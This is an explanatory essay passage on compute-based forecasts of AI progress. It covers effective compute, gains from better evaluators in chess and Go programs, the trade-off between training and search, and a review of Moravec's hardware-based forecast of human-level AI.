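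The disagreement is older than Moravec's article. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated when sufficient hardware would arrive and when the software would be created as separate questions, although he thought both could happen within the first third of the 21st century.

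### Effective compute

Forecasters can account for better software by converting it into an equivalent amount of compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as gains in compute efficiency, meaning that better algorithms, data and training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. If this year's methods need half the compute of last year's to reach the same capability, the same machine provides twice as much effective compute as it did last year.

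In the invented example at the start of this section, better evaluation adds 30 Elo a year, equivalent to 0.6 doublings of compute at 50 Elo per doubling. Over 15 years, the program gets ten real doublings and nine equivalent ones, while a program with a frozen evaluator would get only the ten real ones. The 19 effective doublings add 950 Elo. The slope is now correct for a fixed program, and the forecaster has to state separately how much of the growth will come from hardware and how much from software.

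The method works only if someone measures the efficiency gain independently, and the gain depends on the hardware they use. In the two-way example, the same new program reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.7 on old hardware and 110 on new hardware. The measured gain also changes if the rating curve flattens. If doubling compute adds 25 Elo instead of 50, an improvement of 30 Elo a year counts as 1.2 doublings instead of 0.6. Algorithmic progress then seems twice as fast, although the evaluator is improving at the same rate.

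Stockfish 13 matched the strength of Stockfish 3, released eight years earlier, with 1/32 of the compute, so the compute needed for a given strength halved about every 19 months. That rate comes from one program playing very short games, over a period in which its developers replaced the evaluation function. It gives no reason to expect the same reduction over the next eight years.

Some improvements in evaluation have no equivalent in compute. A better checker, for example, can raise the limit on what a language model achieves by repeated sampling, which more samples cannot do. Against the adversary that exploited KataGo's blind spot, the retrained network did better with 32 visits per move than the old one with ten million, so in those games retraining helped more than a 300,000-fold increase in search. The factor would be far smaller in ordinary games between the two networks, and an average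 over all games would hide the difference.

Scores for overall capability have the same weakness. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led its Capabilities Index with a score of 166, and was ahead on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. A forecast of the index would therefore not predict how well the next model writes software.

A forecaster also has to say whether the compute goes into training or into each use of the system. Jones found in Hex that ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search. Suppose that training a program takes as much compute as its search uses over a million moves of play. Increasing the training tenfold then adds the compute of 9 million moves, once. Increasing the search 15-fold adds the compute of 14 moves to every move the program plays. Extra search takes less total compute if the program will play fewer than about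 640,000 moves, and extra training takes less if it will play more.

The extra search compute needed for a given gain also depends on which slope the forecaster accepts. With Thompson and colleagues' main estimate for chess, a gain of 100 Elo takes 2.6 times the compute. With their estimate from changes, it takes 12 times. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, cheaper hardware offsets the first increase in about two years and the second in more than five. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to become too expensive as hardware improves more slowly. That warning is most serious for a system whose evaluator no longer improves, because more compute is then its only source of progress.

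### Questions for a compute-based forecast

The errors in these examples come from four checkable assumptions. The first is that the evaluator stayed fixed while the slope was measured. If it did, the slope measures the effect of compute alone, and any gains from better evaluation are additional. If the evaluator improved, the forecast already includes future improvements in evaluation, and adding them as algorithmic progress would count them twice.

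The second assumption is that the target lies within the range of the measurements. Houdini 3 gained 237 Elo when its search doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 nodes per move. A forecaster who extrapolated from that doubling alone would have predicted a gain of 2,370 Elo over the next ten, but the program gained 1,246.

The third is that the evaluator's errors are mostly random, or at least that a deeper search can correct them. With systematic errors, average performance can keep following the trend while one class of tasks hardly improves, so a forecast of the average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

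The last assumption is that evaluation will keep improving at its past rate. In the invented example, ten doublings over 15 years add 950 points if that rate holds, 725 if it halves, and 500 if evaluation stops improving. The rate depends on researchers, data and training compute, so the forecaster has to predict these as well. The rate can also rise. Christiano wanted to know how much chess programs had gained from better software alone because he expected AI to take over part of AI research, which could make software improve much faster.

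Moravec's forecast for the 2020s can now serve as a test case for forecasting from compute when evaluators also improve. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-designed features. Past 100 MIPS, they learned unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything they used. Because the programs improved along with the computers, the trend cannot show how well the old programs would have performed on faster computers.

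The target was also far outside the range of his data. His examples from robot vision end at 10,000 MIPS, where he writes that "The data fades", and some of them were demonstrations that took an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. Human-level performance needed 10,000 times more computing power, or 13 more doublings. Deep Blue was about five doublings short of the target, but it could only play chess.

Hanson's objection about missing knowledge concerns systematic error. A program that lacks some kind of knowledge fails on every problem that requires it, even on a faster computer. Kasparov exploited such gaps in Deep Blue in 1996. Parity in chess was weak evidence about tasks for which nobody had yet written a good program.

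For the future rate of improvement, Moravec relied on a commercial robotics industry that did not yet exist. He hoped it would grow larger than the whole information industry and pay for the experiments and data that AI required. The money and data for today's AI came mainly from software and the internet. His title refers only to hardware, and his trend in the price of computing supports a forecast about hardware much better than it supports any date for human-level AI. The very capable AI systems of the 2020s do not confirm his brain estimate, since they rely on large neural networks trained on far more powerful machines than the cheap ones in his forecast.
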